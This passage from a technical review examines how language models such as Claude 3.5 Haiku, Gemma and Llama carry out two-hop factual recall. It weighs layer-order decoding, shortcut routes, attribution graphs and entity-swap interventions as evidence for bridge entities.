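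|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.24 | **5.61** | **5.59** | 4.06 |
| Global | 5.76 | **5.93** | 3.33 | **6.94** |
| Local | 5.10 | **5.88** | 2.54 | **6.36** |

The answer still becomes decodable before the first bridge entity, but only 0.2 layers earlier with the global filter and 0.8 with the local one, compared with 1.4 without filtering. This inversion disappears for the second bridge entity but now appears for the third. GPT-J's one inversion disappears under both filters, and Llama 3's inversion on three-hop questions disappears under the local filter.

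The second bridge's average falls from 5.59 to 3.33 or 2.54. Discarding texts can't make an entity appear earlier in any single question, so the average must have fallen because questions in which the second bridge appeared late lost all their hits and dropped out. The filtered and unfiltered rows therefore cover different sets of questions, and differences of a layer or two between them mean little.

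Even so, the early hits probably don't come from text unrelated to the question. If the local filter had discarded texts at random, the name in the example above would have moved from about layer 4 to about layer 14, but the real answers moved only to layer 5.1. The early hits could still be guesses of the right type that happen to be correct. For example, the filter will tend to keep a text about the capital of some country because it resembles a question about a capital, and that text may happen to name Tokyo. The filter also cannot detect facts that the model retrieves during the second run of Patchscopes.

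The noise intervention doesn't use Patchscopes, so accidental hits can't affect it. Its result for GPT-J shows that information that depends on the source entity had reached the last few tokens in shallow layers and mattered there. For Llama 3, the intervention gives much weaker evidence that the answers decoded at layer 4 are real. A better control would insert last-position states from other questions that also ask for a capital and count how often Tokyo appears.

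### Shortcuts

If a model linked "Imagine" directly to Tokyo, the answer would also become decodable before the bridges. Liu and colleagues did not filter out such shortcuts. They don't treat them as a competing explanation, because in their account a shortcut is a case where early recall decides the answer. How many of the inverted questions involve shortcuts is still in dispute.

Neither of their tests can distinguish a shortcut from a step-by-step computation. The filters keep texts that resemble the question, including any that mention a direct association with the song. The noise disturbs the source entity, which both kinds of computation need, so it would degrade the answer in either case.

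Researchers could also filter the questions with shortened prompts, as Biran and colleagues did, and check whether the inversions become rarer. They could also replace the bridge entity at the source position, for instance Lennon with Beyoncé. If the model still answered "Tokyo", it probably took a shortcut. If it answered "Washington", Lennon affected the original answer even though Tokyo became decodable first.

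### Two routes at once in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A model might also use both a shortcut and the bridge entity on the same question. Suppose a direct association adds 1 to the logit of the right answer at layer 5, and a route through the bridge adds 3 more at layer 20. The strongest wrong answer has a logit of 2. A sensitive decoder detects the right answer at layer 5, perhaps before it detects the bridge, but the model answers correctly only because of the second route.

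Lindsey and colleagues found two such routes in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They used an attribution graph, a diagram of which internal features contribute to which others on one prompt. Building it takes four steps:

1. Train a replacement for the model's MLPs that computes similar outputs from features that are easier to interpret. Theirs has 30 million features, of which only a few are active at a time.
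2. Run the prompt, keep the original model's attention weights fixed, and add error terms for whatever the replacement gets wrong.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output, and remove the features and links that contribute little.
4. Read examples of text that activate each remaining feature, and group features with similar meanings.

In the resulting graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate others that promote the names of capitals. The Texas features and the capital-promoting features then both raise the probability of "Austin". The Dallas features also link to the features that promote "Austin" without going through Texas.

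The links in such a graph are better evidence of dependence than a layer profile is. If Texas features contribute to "Austin", they are part of the computation, regardless of the layer where a decoder first finds either name. But the graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features that promote capitals, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for "capital" weakened the features that promote capitals but left the Texas features largely unchanged.

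When Lindsey and colleagues swapped the model's Texas features for California features, it answered "Sacramento". Dallas was still in the prompt, so the direct link from Dallas to "Austin" should still have been present, but it was too weak to preserve the answer. The route through the state can therefore outweigh the direct one, at least when the injected features are strong. Swaps to places other than US states sometimes needed stronger injections, perhaps because those features fit less naturally into the computation.

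Lindsey and colleagues found their graphs informative for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes. Because the method copies the attention weights from the original model, it can't explain why one position attends to another. The graph is good evidence that both routes can exist in one model on one prompt, but not that they are common.

### Replications on open models

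Other groups have since found the Texas step in smaller models. In a joint review from August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe a graph of Gemma-2-2B for the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". Texas features became active first, followed by features that promote "Austin". Here too, some paths ran directly from Dallas to Austin. Because "capital" comes after "Dallas" in this prompt, the model can't complete both hops at "Dallas".

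Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct directly, which avoids the errors of a replacement model. For the Dallas question, they traced 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with clear descriptions. These 23 fell into the same six groups that the study of Claude had found. The Texas neurons are in layers 6 and 21, before the neurons that promote "Austin" in layers 30 and 31, as step-by-step reasoning predicts. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states.

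They also varied the activity of a single neuron in layer 23 on 50 questions about state capitals. For most of the questions, this changed the top answer from the capital to the state. The neuron therefore seems to help with the second hop, and when it doesn't, the model answers with the bridge entity instead. Models often make the same mistake without any intervention.

On the Dallas question, *ADAG* (2026), which describes such circuits automatically, found many weak groups of neurons for other states and their capitals, but these groups hardly affected the output. Broad recall would produce roughly this result, but so would neurons that respond to several states at once.

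*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) covers more questions, 50 with a US state as the bridge entity and 50 with a country. An automated method found a group of bridge features in 97 of them, and human reviewers found some in two of the remaining three. Switching the groups off lowered the probability of the right answer and doubling them raised it, including on questions that the model had originally got wrong. So a model can represent the bridge entity in a way that makes the right answer more likely and still answer wrongly. However, features that promote "Austin" directly would pass the same test if the method had mislabelled them as Texas features. Replacing one state's features with another's, as in the Claude study, gives stronger evidence because it should produce a specific new answer.

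Layer numbers for features also need careful interpretation. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compared prompts that differ in one entity, such as Dallas and Oakland. Features that carried over between prompts averaged layer 6.3, and those that promote a particular output averaged layer 16.4. A feature specific to Texas shouldn't carry over to a question about Oakland, so the 6.3 average is weak evidence of where the bridge entity appears.

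### What layer order can show

If a model really represents the answer at "is" in an earlier layer than it represents the bridge entity anywhere, that early representation of the answer can't have come from the bridge. This is the strongest conclusion that layer order allows. A decoder may miss a bridge entity that is present, and later computation that uses the bridge may still determine the model's output.

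Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, give examples of a bridge entity that appears late and matters, and of one that appears early but apparently doesn't matter. They asked Gemma-3-4B-it, a 34-layer model, for the capital of the state or country that contains a given city, and studied the 25 US questions and 30 world questions that it answered correctly. They read the model's hidden states with the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a hidden state affects later outputs. To change the bridge entity, they removed the hidden state's component in the direction of the old name and added four times as much in the direction of the new one.

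| Test | US cities | World cities |
|---|---|---|
| Order at last position (Jacobian lens) | Bridge before answer in 92% | Answer no later than bridge in 77% |
| Swapping the bridge at the city gives the new capital | 92% | 98% |
| Swapping the bridge at the last position gives the new capital | At most 8% | At most 22% |

In the world questions, the capital usually becomes decodable at the last position no later than the country, which by itself would suggest a shortcut. But swapping the country at the city's name changed the answer to the new country's capital 98% of the time, slightly more often than for the US questions. So even if the bridge entity doesn't become decodable before the answer at one position, the model may still use it at another. The swap may exaggerate how much the country normally matters, because it adds four times as much as it removes. Copying the whole hidden state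 at the city's name from another prompt worked about as well, but that may also transfer a capital the model has already worked out.

The US questions show the opposite problem. Zahedi and colleagues conclude that the model works out the capital from the state's name at "Dallas", and that the copy of the name at the last position, "is", plays no part. "Texas" is readable at "is" from layer 23 and "Austin" from layer 26, as one would expect if the model looked up the capital there. But swapping Texas for California at that position made the model answer "California" instead of "Sacramento". Copying the whole hidden state from a question about Oakland shows that the answer depends on the city's position up to layer 24 and on the last position from layer 25.

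That conclusion is plausible but not certain. In upper layers, the injected directions increasingly push the model to output the word itself, so the swap could have made it output "California" before a second hop could happen. A better test would inject a state that represents California without making the model more likely to output the name. Still, the result agrees with what Wang and colleagues found in their small models, where the bridge entity was decodable before the answer depended on it.

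The apparent order also depends on the decoder. At the city's name, the US state was decodable from layer 7 with the Jacobian lens (the median across questions), but only from layer 22 with the logit lens. If another method first detected the capital at layer 15, the state would seem to come before the capital with the Jacobian lens and after it with the logit lens, even though the model was the same.
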